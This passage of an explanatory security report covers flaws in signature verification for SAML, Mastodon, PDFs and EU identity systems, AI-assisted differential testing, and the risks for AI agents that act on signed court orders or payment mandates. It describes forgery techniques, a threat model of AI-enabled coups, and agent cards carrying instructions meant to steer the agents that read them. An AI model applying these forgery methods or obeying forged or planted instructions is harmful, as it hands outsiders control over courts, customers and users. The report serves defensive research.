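Neither error was dangerous alone. No real identity provider is known to use processing instructions in its assertions, so the incorrect canonicalization by itself would at worst have caused a valid assertion to be rejected. Node-SAML 5.1.0 fixed the flaw by taking the user's name only from the text it had verified. Trojanowska-Korepta notes that the signature library still canonicalizes incorrectly, but that this no longer affects security.

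### Rearranging a post on Mastodon

The same kind of mismatch can occur in other formats, including PDF. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one in Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers. The servers send each other signed messages in JSON-LD, a format for describing things and the relationships between them.

Mastodon users can "boost" a post, which shares it with their followers, and later undo the boost. The signed message that undoes a boost contains a full description of the boost. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P2DWB2SK · mastodon* explains that an attacker could rearrange this message so that the receiving server processed it as a new boost.

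It is as if the court withdrew an order by sending a notice with the whole order inside it. JSON-LD software can convert such a notice into a list of simple statements:

- N is a notice of withdrawal.
- N withdraws O.
- O is an order.
- O demands customer B's messages.

Mastodon put a list of this kind into standard form, hashed it, and checked the signature against that hash. But it acted on the item at the top of the original file. An attacker could move O to the top and put N in a separate group further down. The statements stayed the same, so the signature was still valid, but the server now read an order where the court had sent a withdrawal. The format would have recorded which group each statement belonged to, changing the hash, but Mastodon's software dropped the group names.

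The practical harm was modest because the attacker could only make a victim appear to share something they had once shared and then withdrawn. Doyensec, the security firm that checked the finding, gave it 5.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, but also rated it high because the attack completely bypassed the signature check.

Doyensec recommended that Mastodon reject signed messages that contain such groups, which Mastodon itself never sends. Keeping the group names would have been a cleaner fix, but Doyensec warned that it would change the hash of every signed message. Servers running the old software and servers running the new software would then reject each other's signatures until everyone had upgraded.

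OSV's *CVE-2026-46349* (2026), published on 24 June, lists versions 4.5.10, 4.4.17 and 4.3.23 as fixed. OSV published records of two related Mastodon flaws the same day. One flaw, *CVE-2026-48028* (2026), let an attacker remove entries from a signed message. The other, *CVE-2026-50128* (2026), let an attacker change which websites could credit a user as an author, because an error in a definition meant the signature didn't protect that field.

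### Returning the text that was checked

All these attacks make an application read different text from the text the verifier checked. This mismatch is easy to overlook when the verifier returns only "valid", which does not identify the text it applies to. Gajek, Liao and Schwenk pointed this out in 2007. A safer verifier would return the exact bytes it hashed, and the application would read only those bytes.

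Somorovsky and colleagues call this rule "only process what is hashed". They argue that under this rule, a forged assertion can reach the application only if it has its own valid signature. SimpleSAMLphp, one of the two systems that passed all their tests, did something similar. It copied each assertion into a separate document, checked that the signature covered that whole document, and took the user's details only from that document.

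The rule would have defeated most of the attacks in this section:

- In the wrapped message, the application would receive the genuine order to keep customer A's messages.
- In the sentence with a comment, it would receive the whole sentence, including "Do not".
- After void canonicalization of an order, it would receive an empty string and have nothing to obey.

ruby-saml's two-parser flaw needs more care. The verifier really did hash the forged assertion, so it would have returned the forgery. The rule has to apply inside the verifier too. GitHub's advice amounts to this: the verifier should read the expected hash only from the SignedInfo whose signature it has checked, and the application should then read only the text that matches that hash.

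The rule is old and simple, but Somorovsky and colleagues found that developers rarely followed it. One reason is that the verifier may run on a different machine from the application. For example, a security gateway might check messages and forward the valid ones whole, leaving the application with no record of which part the gateway checked. Another reason is that applications may need unsigned parts of a message, such as the envelope around the assertion.

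The researchers proposed two compromises. The verifier can delete unsigned text but keep the outer structure, so that the application still receives a message in the expected format. Or it can attach a secret random number to the signed elements and have the application ignore elements without it. If the number has 128 bits, a forger has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it. But SAML's format rules don't allow such extra labels, so adding them in the obvious way would make the message invalid.

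Even if the software returns only the text it checked, that text may be unsuitable for its new purpose. In the 2012 attack on OneLogin, the signed text was a description of the provider's settings, and an application that received it would still have had to notice that it was not an assertion. Mastodon's signed statements did not record which item belonged at the top, so the receiving server could not determine from the hashed text alone what the sender wanted it to do. The signer has to include everything that the reader will rely on, such as the type of document and the recipient.

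The internet provider's safest arrangement is to let the AI system read only the text that the verifier returns. If the system received the whole rearranged message, it would have two orders and the answer "valid", with no indication of which order the court had signed.

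## Have official documents and government identity systems been affected?

Researchers have altered signed PDF files so that nearly every popular viewer still showed the signatures as valid, and they have logged in under other people's names through government identity software. These were demonstrations, and apparently there are no publicly known victims of either kind of forgery.

Many official documents circulate as signed PDFs. *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019) reports that Austrian authorities sign every document they issue and that Austria publishes its new laws as signed PDFs. EU courts can admit signed documents as evidence.

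### How a signed PDF can grow

A PDF consists mainly of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images. A table after the objects gives each one's position in the file, and a trailer after the table gives the table's position. Software reads the file from the end, so it finds the trailer first, then the table, then the objects.

This order makes it easy to change a PDF without rewriting it. A program adds new objects at the end of the file, followed by a new table and a new trailer. If the new table points to a new version of page 1, the viewer shows that version, although the old one is still in the file. This is called incremental saving, and programs use it to add comments, form entries and signatures.

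A PDF signature has a field called ByteRange, which lists the bytes the signature covers. Suppose the court's order is 10,000 bytes long and the field reads [0 6000 8000 2000]. The verifier hashes 6,000 bytes starting at position 0 and 2,000 bytes starting at position 8,000. The gap between them holds the signature.

If a forger appends 1,500 bytes containing a new page 1, the signed bytes stay the same and the hash still matches, but the viewer shows the forged page. The verifier can detect that the signed part ends at byte 10,000 and the file at byte 11,500, but it can't treat every longer file as a forgery, because a second signature on a contract is also appended as an update. The PDF specification did not include a procedure for deciding which updates to accept.

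### Three ways past the viewers

Mladenov and colleagues, most of them at Ruhr University Bochum, tested 22 PDF viewers and fooled 21. The attacker needed one PDF with a genuine signature, such as an Amazon invoice, but no private key. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the viewer displayed the forged content with the same signs of validity as the original.

Their first method damages the signature's own data. It fooled four viewers, including Adobe Acrobat Reader DC, which resisted the other two methods. If the ByteRange field was missing, Adobe's program could not tell which bytes to check but still reported that all signatures were valid.

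The second method, the incremental saving attack, worked on 11 viewers. Its plain form worked on only two, because most viewers checked for updates made after signing. The researchers therefore left out the new table and trailer. The signature check then detected no update, while the display code accepted the damaged file and showed the forged content. Other viewers required every update to a signed file to contain a signature. They accepted a copy of the old signature because they didn't check whether it covered the update.

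The third method, which adapts signature wrapping to PDF, fooled 17 viewers, 14 of them with a single file. The attacker moves the second signed stretch further down the file and changes the ByteRange to match, for instance to [0 6000 9500 2000]. The verifier hashes the same bytes in the same order, so the hash matches. But the gap between the signed stretches has grown from 2,000 to 3,500 bytes, and the viewer displays whatever the attacker puts there.

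The only viewer that resisted everything was Adobe Reader 9 for Linux, last updated in 2013.

Mladenov and colleagues proposed a stricter check. If the ByteRange is [a b c d], the verifier should insist that:

- a is 0, so that the signature covers the start of the file
- b and d are greater than 0, and c is greater than b
- c + d equals the length of the file
- the gap contains only the hexadecimal digits of the signature

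The appended page fails the third test, because 8,000 + 2,000 does not equal 11,500. The wrapped file fails the fourth test, because the gap contains forged objects. The drawback is that on a contract with two signatures, only the later signature covers the whole file, so a viewer would have to show that the earlier one is valid for an earlier version of the file.

Vendors repaired the reported flaws but mostly did not adopt this rule. Instead, they drew up lists of objects that an update to a signed file must not contain, such as new pages (Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021, *Shadow Attacks*).

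### Official validation services

Some organisations send signed files to an online service that returns a report. Mladenov and colleagues examined eight of these services and fooled six, including services used in Austria and Slovenia and one run by DocuSign, a large American signing company. They could not test the seventh because it rejected even their genuine files. Only the eighth resisted, and it was a newer version of another of the eight.

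That service was a demonstration of DSS, the European Commission's open-source library for creating and checking signatures. Its report has one field for the result and another for the signature's scope. For a file with a forged update, version 5.2 returned TOTAL-PASSED and reported the signature's scope as the full PDF. Version 5.3.1 resisted the attack. A correct report would state in the scope field that the signature covers only part of the file, so a downstream application that reads only the result could miss this warning even when DSS works properly.

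*Security Evaluation* (2021), the researchers' online list of results, marks the Austrian and Slovenian services as fixed. It lists DocuSign as "not fixed yet", but this entry appears beneath a note that the services had already been repaired.

### Hiding text before the signature

In a shadow attack, the attacker helps write the document before it is signed, whereas the 2019 attacks start with a document that somebody else has finished and signed. Suppose a lawyer drafts an order for a judge to sign and puts two versions of page 1 in the file, with the file's cross-reference table pointing to the harmless one. The judge reads that version and signs. The lawyer then appends a new table that points to the other version. This update contains no new page, so a viewer that checks only for forbidden objects finds nothing wrong. The signature also covers the forged page, because it was in the file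 when the judge signed.

Mainka and colleagues call this variant hide-and-replace. They also laid a picture over text and made the picture disappear after signing, and they replaced a font so that the same stored characters appeared as different digits.

The researchers tested 29 viewers, counting versions for different operating systems separately. Sixteen accepted at least one kind of attack without any warning. Ten more showed a warning, but they showed the same one for permitted changes, such as a second signature, so it would not have helped the user much. The remaining three, all on macOS, resisted the attacks because they declared the signature invalid after any update to the document.

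By December 2020, vendors had fixed 15 of the 26 affected programs, and several makers of the other 11 had never replied. Adobe's repaired version compares the document with and without the update. LibreOffice, a free office suite, now notifies the user that the signature covers only part of the document if someone has updated it after it was signed.

Shadow attacks require more access than the 2019 attacks, because a stranger who downloads a signed order cannot hide text in it after it has been signed. The likely attackers are employees, business partners or opposing parties who prepare documents for others to sign.

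### Certified documents

PDF also has a second kind of signature, called a certification. The first signer certifies the document and chooses whether others may make no changes, may fill in forms and add signatures, or may also add annotations. Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Breaking the Specification* that the US Government Publishing Office and the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia publish certified documents.

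These permissions allow more than they appear to, because an annotation can be a text box of any size, anywhere on the page. The researchers took a certified contract and covered the price per share with an annotation that read $100,000,000. In 15 of 26 viewers, the bar at the top of the window still showed the certification as valid, with no warning.

Where annotations were forbidden but further signatures were allowed, the attacker could add a signature instead, and this fooled eight viewers. A signature can have a visible box containing text or a picture, which the attacker can place over the original text. The attacker can also make the certificate behind the signature.

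A careful user could have caught most of these forgeries by opening the panels that list annotations and signatures, but the researchers found programming errors that hid the additions from those panels in many viewers. Only the macOS versions of PDF Editor 6 Pro and PDFelement Pro resisted every attack. Both reported the certification as invalid if the document had any annotation, which violates the PDF standard. Stricter permissions didn't always help, because 11 of the 26 viewers applied the permission levels incorrectly.

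Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released patches in late 2020 and early 2021. Adobe also fixed a related flaw that let an attacker add a script to a certified document and run it with special privileges.

It is debatable whether PDF viewers can fix such problems by themselves. Zumbiehl (2010), in *Collisions in PDF Signatures*, described a way to change the appearance of a signed PDF and warned readers not to believe vendors who promised a repair, because the fault was in the standard. Mainka and colleagues took a similar view of incremental saving, arguing that a viewer cannot both follow the standard and be secure. Adobe's repair suggests a compromise, in which a viewer accepts an update but checks whether it changes what the reader sees. Rohlmann and colleagues wanted the standard to forbid the most dangerous annotations in certified documents, and joined the official process for revising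 it.

### New flaws in 2025 and 2026

Foxit, whose viewers the Bochum researchers had fooled in all three studies, has since had several more signature flaws:

- A script in a PDF could change an annotation and then clear the record that the file had been modified. NVD's *CVE-2025-55311* lists this as fixed in versions 13.2 and 2025.2.
- A script could wait until somebody signed the document and then change other pages. Rapid7's *Foxit Reader* (2026) explains that the signer would have reviewed a normal-looking document. Version 2025.2.1 fixed this.
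- A pop-up could report that a certified document was valid although somebody had moved, duplicated or restyled its signature fields. MITRE's *Foxit PDF Editor/Reader's signature-validation pop-up reports modified certified documents as valid* (2026) credits three researchers at the Federal University of Santa Catarina in Brazil.

The last flaw, published in August 2026, closely resembles the attack with added signatures from five years earlier. It concerns what Foxit displays to a human user, so it would not necessarily affect an AI system that uses a separate validation library.

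Adobe has published less detail about its own recent flaws. NVD's *CVE-2025-64787* and *CVE-2025-64786* each describe a failure to verify signatures properly in Acrobat Reader that could give an attacker "limited unauthorized write access". Neither explains what a forged document would have looked like. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27221* (2026) describes a third flaw, in which faulty certificate validation let an attacker imitate a signer's identity. Adobe (2026) released the fix in March.

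Libraries that handle PDFs without displaying them can inherit flaws too. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5588 pdfbox* (2026) tracks an error in the Fedora version of PDFBox, a widely used Java library. A component for checking composite signatures, which combine several signatures in one, accepted an empty list as valid. The composite format was still a draft, so few real documents are likely to have used it. Authlib had the same flaw in its handling of tokens.

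None of these entries describes an attack on a real victim. Adobe knew of no exploits for the flaws it fixed in March, and the US assessment attached to the August Foxit entry lists exploitation as "none". This is only weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because successful forgeries can go unnoticed. But forgers may also have little need for these methods, since they can simply edit a document that has no signature. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) reports that most documents that people exchange as PDFs to certify something are unsigned.

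### What a machine reads

The viewer tests checked what a person sees, but the internet provider's AI system would more likely receive text that a program has extracted from the file. A signed PDF can therefore contain three different texts: the text in the signed bytes, the text displayed on the page and the text the program extracts.

Some of the attacks above make the difference visible, because the researchers noted how a suspicious user might discover them:

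| Manipulation | What the page shows | What copying or searching finds |
|---|---|---|
| Font replaced after signing | forged account number | signed account number |
| Picture laid over text before signing | the picture | the text underneath |
| Annotation laid over a certified price | forged price | the original price, still in the file |

Replacing the font could mislead a person but not an AI system that reads the PDF's character codes. A PDF stores text as these codes, and the font determines the shape displayed for each one. The new font changes only the shapes, so the AI system would still get the account number that the signer approved.

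Hiding text under a picture is more dangerous. In one example from Mainka and colleagues, the signer sees "Sign me to get the reward!" while the text underneath reads "You are fired!". To deceive a person, the attacker must remove the picture after signing, and the viewer could detect that change. To deceive a program that extracts only text, the attacker may not have to change anything after signing. Suppose the lawyer's draft shows the judge a picture of an order to keep customer A's messages, but the text underneath orders the provider to send customer B's messages to the lawyer. After the judge signs the file, the AI system reads the order to send customer B's messages.

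The signature would be valid and would cover every byte, so comparing versions or checking the file's length would not help. Requiring the application to read only the content that the verifier hashed would not help either, because that content includes the hidden order. The system would have to detect that the extracted text differs from what the page shows.

A program that ignores annotations would read the original price, while one that includes them might return both prices without showing which is on top.

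In 2017, Markwood and others used a similar method to deceive plagiarism detectors and document indexes. They built fonts that displayed one text while the file stored another. Mladenov and colleagues cite this work and suggest that the same trick could change the bank account number on a signed invoice.

None of the three Bochum studies tested what a text extractor would read from a forged file. Mainka and colleagues left out libraries because a library displays no page on which to judge the attack, and online services for a similar reason. Their figure of 16 out of 29 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a forged file would fool an AI system.

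### Logging in as another citizen

Governments also use signatures to confirm people's identities. A German identity card has a chip that lets its holder prove their name and address to a website. The holder enters a PIN, and an authentication server then sends the website a signed SAML response through the holder's browser.

In November 2018 the security company SEC Consult published a flaw in the Governikus Autent SDK, a software kit that websites used to process these replies. The reply travels as a parameter in a web address, which can contain the same parameter twice. When it did, the kit checked the signature on one and the website read the other. An attacker could log in with their own card, keep the genuine reply and add a second one with somebody else's details.

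SEC Consult showed this on a demonstration website by logging in as Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. The kit verified a signature but did not check that the website would read the same reply that the signature covered. The attack left the card's chip and the server's signing key untouched. An attacker could have posed as any cardholder on a website that relied on the name and address in the reply. Websites that recognised returning users by a pseudonym from the card were harder to attack, because the attacker would have needed to know the victim's pseudonym. Governikus released a corrected version, 3.8.1.2, in August 2018, before the flaw became public.

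The following year SEC Consult reported two flaws in eIDAS-Node, software from the European Commission that connects the identity systems of EU countries. An Italian who wants to use a German public service logs in through Italy's system, and the Italian node sends the German node a signed reply. The German node must check that the certificate behind the signature belongs to the Italian node.

eIDAS-Node carried out a trust check on the key but ignored the answer, a flaw catalogued as CVE-2019-18633. The related flaw CVE-2019-18632 let an attacker sign an altered reply with a forged certificate. Behind a vulnerable node, the attacker could have posed as any person or company that could log in from another EU country. SEC Consult confirmed the problem in version 2.1, and the Commission fixed it in version 2.3.1 in October 2019.

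No misuse of the German or the European flaw seems to have become public. Victims might not have noticed, because the service's records would have shown an ordinary login in their name.

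## How are these flaws found, and how common are they?

A common way to find bugs is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Instrumentation can also stop the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Neither technique detects false acceptance, because a verifier that accepts a forged court order returns "valid", one of its two normal answers, without crashing. The tester can recognize the error only by already knowing that the right answer was "invalid".

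A person can work out the right answer for a few dozen inputs but not for millions. A program could work out millions, but it would be another verifier and might have errors of its own.

Differential testing finds these flaws by giving the same input to many verifiers and comparing their answers. Suppose four libraries reject a certificate chain and a fifth accepts it. Unless the standard allows either answer, at least one library is wrong, probably the one that accepted the chain. The method suits verifiers because dozens of them implement the same standards and read the same files.

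### Certificates stitched together from parts

*Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) applied differential testing to certificates. The researchers collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and recombined their parts, because libraries reject random bytes before reaching the interesting checks. Their program built each new certificate by taking almost every field from a different real one, adding up to ten optional fields, and occasionally changing whether a field was marked critical. It then signed the result with the key of a test authority that all the libraries trusted.

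They had picked nine libraries but dropped one, cryptlib, because it did not check certificate chains. Where the check should have been, its code had a comment calling the check "still too risky to enable by default". They tested the other eight, along with several browsers, on 8,127,600 of these "frankencerts". Fewer than one in a hundred caused a disagreement, and the disagreements fell into 208 patterns. The researchers read the source code and traced these patterns to 15 underlying causes.

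Some of the causes were serious. MatrixSSL, a library for small devices, let the holder of any certificate in the oldest X.509 format act as an authority, much as the bakery could in 2002. GnuTLS was supposed to allow this only for roots the user had installed, but two mismatched settings extended it to everyone. No real certificate chain in the collection would have triggered the GnuTLS error.

The libraries' own tests covered little. OpenSSL came with 44 test certificates, but only two were for testing whether it could authenticate the other side of a connection. MatrixSSL had nine test certificates, yet it held a US government certification for cryptographic software.

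Sometimes most of the libraries were wrong. In one test, the last certificate in the chain marked its holder as an authority, although the authority that issued it did not have permission to create further authorities. The standard allows this, but only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted the chain, and MatrixSSL did so only because it ignored such limits.

Frankencerts also missed the GnuTLS flaw in which an error code counted as success. Only a malformed certificate could trigger that flaw, and every frankencert was well formed.

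### Working out what a verifier accepts

Chau, Yahyazadeh and colleagues (2019) write in *Analyzing Semantic Correctness with Symbolic Execution* that earlier research on testing certificates had neglected the RSA signature check itself. They examined it with symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and records the conditions that lead to each result. If a program accepts a byte only when it equals 10, the tool derives that condition from the code without trying all 256 values.

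The RSA block was harder because its parts can vary in length. For a 2048-bit key, the block has 256 bytes. With SHA-256, the hash and the code that identifies the hash function take 51 bytes, and three more bytes are fixed, which leaves 202 bytes of padding. The researchers also treated the lengths as unknowns and required them to add up to 256. If the tool showed that a verifier accepted a block with only eight bytes of padding, the other 194 bytes had to be somewhere the verifier did not check properly, and a forger could use that space.

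Chau and colleagues analysed 15 open-source verifiers and found logic errors in six. Four were vulnerable to new versions of Bleichenbacher's forgery, 13 years after he presented it in a talk.

The method needed source code in C, but several of the same researchers later built a tool that needs only a verifier's answers. In *Morpheus*, Yahyazadeh, Chau and colleagues (2021) used it to test 45 verifiers written in 18 programming languages. They compared each with a reference verifier they had mathematically proved to follow the standard, so a mistake common to all 45 would still show up. Forty departed from the standard, mostly in harmless ways. Thirty-three rejected genuine signatures for leaving out an unused field, which the standard permits, and six accepted forgeries.

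### Reusing old mistakes

When someone finds a flaw, they can save the input that exposed it, along with the correct answer, and try it on other verifiers. Wycheproof, the Google test suite that would have caught Java's all-zero signatures, is a collection of such tests. *CryptoScope* (2025) reports that it has more than 80 test cases, which have helped uncover over 40 bugs. According to *Point Intervention* (2024), the developers of NSS, the library in Firefox, run Wycheproof tests every time its code changes.

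Ready-made tests mainly catch mistakes somebody has already thought of. *A "Final" Security Bug* (2020) describes an error in how Tink, another Google library, created Ed25519 signatures. The programmer had tested the code with the examples in the standard, but those could not reveal the error. The paper's author found it by writing additional tests.

### Letting an AI model choose the next test

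Chai, the system that found the two wolfSSL chain flaws published in 2026, combines differential testing with AI models. Villa and colleagues connected it to 47 libraries in eight programming languages. Thirteen check X.509 certificates, 23 check JSON Web Tokens and 11 check SAML messages.

The search works as follows:

1. Chai starts with a valid message and confirms that the libraries agree about it.
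2. An AI model chooses changes from a catalogue, such as altering a hash or reordering the assertions in a SAML message.
3. An ordinary program makes the changes and signs the message. The model doesn't have to get the encoding right, and Chai can reproduce the message exactly.
4. Every library receives the same bytes and accepts or rejects them.
5. The model looks at the answers, its earlier attempts and a collection of past flaws, then proposes the next change.

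When the libraries disagree, Chai removes the changes one at a time to find the smallest set that still causes the disagreement. An AI model then classifies the result, and a person reviews every report before it goes out.

Several searches run at once, and without coordination they would all try the same famous attacks. Chai therefore divides the work into units, each consisting of one kind of attack and one kind of change, and uses an algorithm called UCB1 to decide which unit to try next. In its standard form, UCB1 gives each unit the score

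average yield + √(2 ln N / n),

where N is the total number of turns so far and n is the number that this unit has had. Suppose there have been 100 turns. A unit that has had 30 of them with an average yield of 0.5 scores about 1.05. A unit that found nothing in two turns scores about 2.15, so it goes next. Only new disagreements count towards the yield.

Chai found 147 distinct patterns of disagreement among the X.509 libraries, using 1,500 certificates and $52.50 worth of AI. The best earlier tool, MLCerts, found 73 with about 500,000 certificates at roughly ten times the cost. Chai missed 43 of those 73, so it does not make MLCerts redundant. The costs cover AI models and graphics processors but not programmers' time, and the X.509 part of Chai alone has about 20,000 lines of code.

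Chai's patterns were also more useful. In many of them, only a few libraries accepted a certificate that the rest rejected, which points to an error in those few. MLCerts mostly found more even splits, where it is hard to tell which libraries are wrong.

Villa and colleagues report more than 100 vulnerabilities and security bugs. The best-supported are the 16 they list in libraries, of which five concern X.509, ten tokens and one SAML. They confirmed all 16 themselves, and the maintainers have acknowledged the five X.509 ones. The other reported flaws are in applications that use the libraries, and many are still under investigation.

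The researchers also tested whether general coding agents could find the two wolfSSL flaws by reading the code. They ran Claude Code and Codex 30 times each, some runs with no hint and others with a hint about the file or the code change. Codex found neither flaw. Claude Code found the one involving overlong chains in 17 runs, including all ten without a hint. It found the subtler one, involving certificates with no key label, only once, so the two agents together found that flaw in 1 of 60 runs. Chai had found the two flaws at a cost of $2.05 and $1.07 respectively, less than a typical run of either agent.

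This comparison favours Chai, because the researchers chose flaws that Chai had already found. But an earlier audit of wolfSSL with Anthropic's Mythos model also missed both. Anthropic's models did find other ways to forge signatures in wolfSSL, including the one with the empty hash, so reading code and comparing answers seem to catch different mistakes.

### Why there is no reliable rate

None of these numbers measures the share of verifiers in use that will accept a forgery. Counts of disagreements are especially misleading, because one error can produce thousands of them. In *DRLGENCERT*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to modify certificates and generated 84,661 that caused disagreements among six libraries, which they traced to 23 flaws.

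Some disagreements between libraries have nothing to do with forgery. In *ParsEval*, Tatschner, Peters and colleagues (2024) tested only whether six libraries could read 186.6 million real certificates. OpenSSL failed on 0.003 per cent, while wolfSSL and Mbed TLS each failed on about 13 per cent. The researchers suspect that wolfSSL and Mbed TLS lack some features. Failing to read a certificate may inconvenience users, but it doesn't cause a library to accept a forgery.

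Differential testing can also miss flaws, because libraries that share a mistake don't disagree. This could happen more often than you'd expect from the number of libraries. The certificates in which wolfSSL and Mbed TLS reported an invalid value were about 98 per cent the same, and Tatschner and colleagues think the two libraries probably share code or design decisions. A mistake in a standard could affect every library that follows it. *0* (2021) shows how zeros can defeat BLS, a signature scheme used in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and blames some of these attacks on the draft standard rather than on the libraries' programmers.

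Counts of reported bugs depend on how hard people look and what they look for. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629. These figures cover bugs of all kinds. The dashboard lists 95 public entries from the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about two thirds of which are memory errors. Seven are failures to check a certificate or the authenticity of data. Two of these involve encryption with a shared secret key, and the other five are signature flaws: three in wolfSSL, one in Botan and one in Mastodon.

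Five out of 95 also can't be treated as a rate, because the public list leaves out reports that are still confidential and, as Villa and colleagues observe, many AI systems concentrate on bugs that a crash can confirm. The total of 5,087 is uncertain too. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without that review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total fell in November because many reports turned out to be duplicates.

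Studies that test a fixed list of verifiers and report how many fail give a better estimate of how common these flaws are. The share that accepted forgeries ranged from roughly one in eight RSA verifiers in the 2021 study to nearly all the PDF viewers in the 2019 one. False acceptance was therefore common in the software researchers chose to examine. But the studies weight an obscure library the same as one with millions of users, and vendors have since fixed many of the flaws.

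The shares also don't measure how often an attacker could use the flaw. The RSA forgeries mostly require a key with a small exponent. Yahyazadeh and colleagues found the exponent 3 in only 0.07 per cent of 1.2 billion certificates collected in 2019. However, a forger needs only one trusted root certificate with that exponent, and many Linux systems still trusted some.

Researchers can measure how often genuine signatures fail verification. *DROIDCCT* (2026) found that Android devices could not verify about two in a million of their own ECDSA signatures, and one in a thousand of those made with a newer form of RSA. Most of these signatures were faulty, so the verifiers were right to reject them. This method can't measure how often verifiers accept forgeries, because honest users don't send them.

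### Software that doesn't check signatures

Package managers, the programs developers use to download other people's code, often don't check signatures at all, so a forger doesn't need a verification flaw to pass off malicious code. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, a study published by Trail of Bits in October, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers by simulating a download server that attackers had taken over. The server added malicious code to popular packages, and an attack counted as successful if that code ran.

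Only the package manager for the Go programming language verified signatures by default:

| Signature checking | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | 1 | Go |
| Available if the user sets it up | 6 | npm, Maven |
| Code for checking missing or incomplete | 9 | Pip, Yarn |
| No signatures to check | 9 | Cargo, Conda |

Checking packages against hashes from a trusted record is another defence. Eleven of the 25, including Go, did this by default, although nine of those did so only if the project already had a lockfile, which records what it is supposed to download. Ryan tested particular setups with default settings, so a careful user could get better protection.

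The internet provider may well have installed its validation library through a package manager. If the package manager doesn't check what it downloads, an attacker who controls the download server could replace the library with one that accepts forged court orders, without finding a flaw in the original.

### Does cheap discovery help attackers or defenders?

An attacker could build something like Chai too. Chai also worked with Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, and cost only tens of dollars to run on each format. An attacker can stop after finding one usable flaw in one library and doesn't have to report it, whereas Villa and colleagues needed two to five hours of human work to prepare each report. Anthropic likewise says that human review is what limits the number of vulnerabilities it can report.

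Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where to look, as the quick demonstrations after the CurveBall patch suggest. Villa and colleagues cite an estimate that the typical time before attackers exploit a known flaw fell from about three weeks in 2025 to 24 hours.

Villa and colleagues nevertheless expect tools like theirs to shift the advantage towards defenders, because one test can check every library at once. That argument is incomplete, since an attacker could use the same test to find every vulnerable library. But only defenders can test a new version before its release. They can also keep each test that exposed a flaw and run it on all later versions, as the developers of NSS do with Wycheproof.

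In the long run this should favour defenders, but only where users install updates quickly. wolfSSL reproduced Chai's more serious finding within about 90 minutes and had a working patch by the next day. But many copies of wolfSSL are built into devices, and each stays vulnerable until its manufacturer releases an update and somebody installs it.

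## What does an AI inherit when it treats a valid signature as proof of authority?

Some researchers want powerful AI systems to answer to the law, not only to whoever controls them. An AI system that obeys court orders has to distinguish them from forgeries, most obviously by checking the court's signature. If the system treats a "valid" result as proof that the court issued the order, a flaw in its signature verification software gives outsiders a way to command it.

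### Why people want AI systems to answer to courts

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in their report *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A coup normally depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. They argue that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. In its summary, Forethought, which published the report, names heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters.

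*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their users too much. The article argues for this most firmly in government work, where officials often have legal immunity and the threat of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard.

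A court order can change what the law requires, although obeying the law doesn't mean obeying every signed file. An internet provider may break the law by handing over a customer's messages without an order, or by refusing to hand them over when it has one. So an AI system could understand the statutes perfectly and still not know what to do until it knew whether the order was genuine.

### The argument

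The case against relying on the signature has three premises:

1. The AI system carries out an order because its verifier returned "valid".
2. The verifier returns "valid" for some files that the key holder never signed.
3. Anyone who finds such a file can therefore use the key holder's authority without having the key.

There is no public record of an AI system obeying signed court orders. The closest cases are systems that let AI agents spend money, because these systems already act on signed instructions.

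### Agents that act on signed instructions

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an AI shopping agent buy things for a user. The user signs mandates stating what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the finished basket. Otherwise, they sign a set of limits beforehand, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own key.

Under the AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant verifies the mandate, compares a hash of the basket with the hash in the mandate, and checks that the purchase stays within any limits. A "valid" result from verification is therefore not enough to complete a sale. But the other checks only compare the purchase with the mandate, and a forger who can write the mandate can also write its limits. Only the signatures and the keys behind them connect the mandate to the user, so the first premise largely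 holds.

AP2 also lets each party delegate its checks to another company. Merchants normally do this in x402, a payment protocol for websites and AI agents. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. An agent requests a page, the website names a price, and the agent sends back a signed payment authorisation. The website forwards the authorisation to a company called a facilitator, which checks it and later moves the money. The website uses the facilitator's answer to decide whether to serve the page.

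The first premise fails when signing is optional. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps AI agents find each other through "agent cards", which list an agent's skills and address. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the specification recommends verifying a card's signature if there is one, but an unsigned card still conforms. Unless the agent reading the card requires a signature, an attacker who can alter the card could therefore delete the signature instead of forging one. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) adds that even a correctly signed card can contain false claims, or instructions meant to influence the agent that reads it.

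Accepting unsigned orders is worse than relying on a flawed verifier, since anyone can type a court's name into an email. This is a good reason to require signatures, but a system that requires them still depends on the program that checks them.

### Flaws in the programs that check mandates

Agent protocols build on existing formats and so can inherit existing errors. AP2's mandates are a kind of JSON Web Token, the format in which Authlib accepted forgeries. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) points out that mandates differ from ordinary tokens because agents use them on their own, outside any session with the user. The user is therefore not there to notice a strange request.

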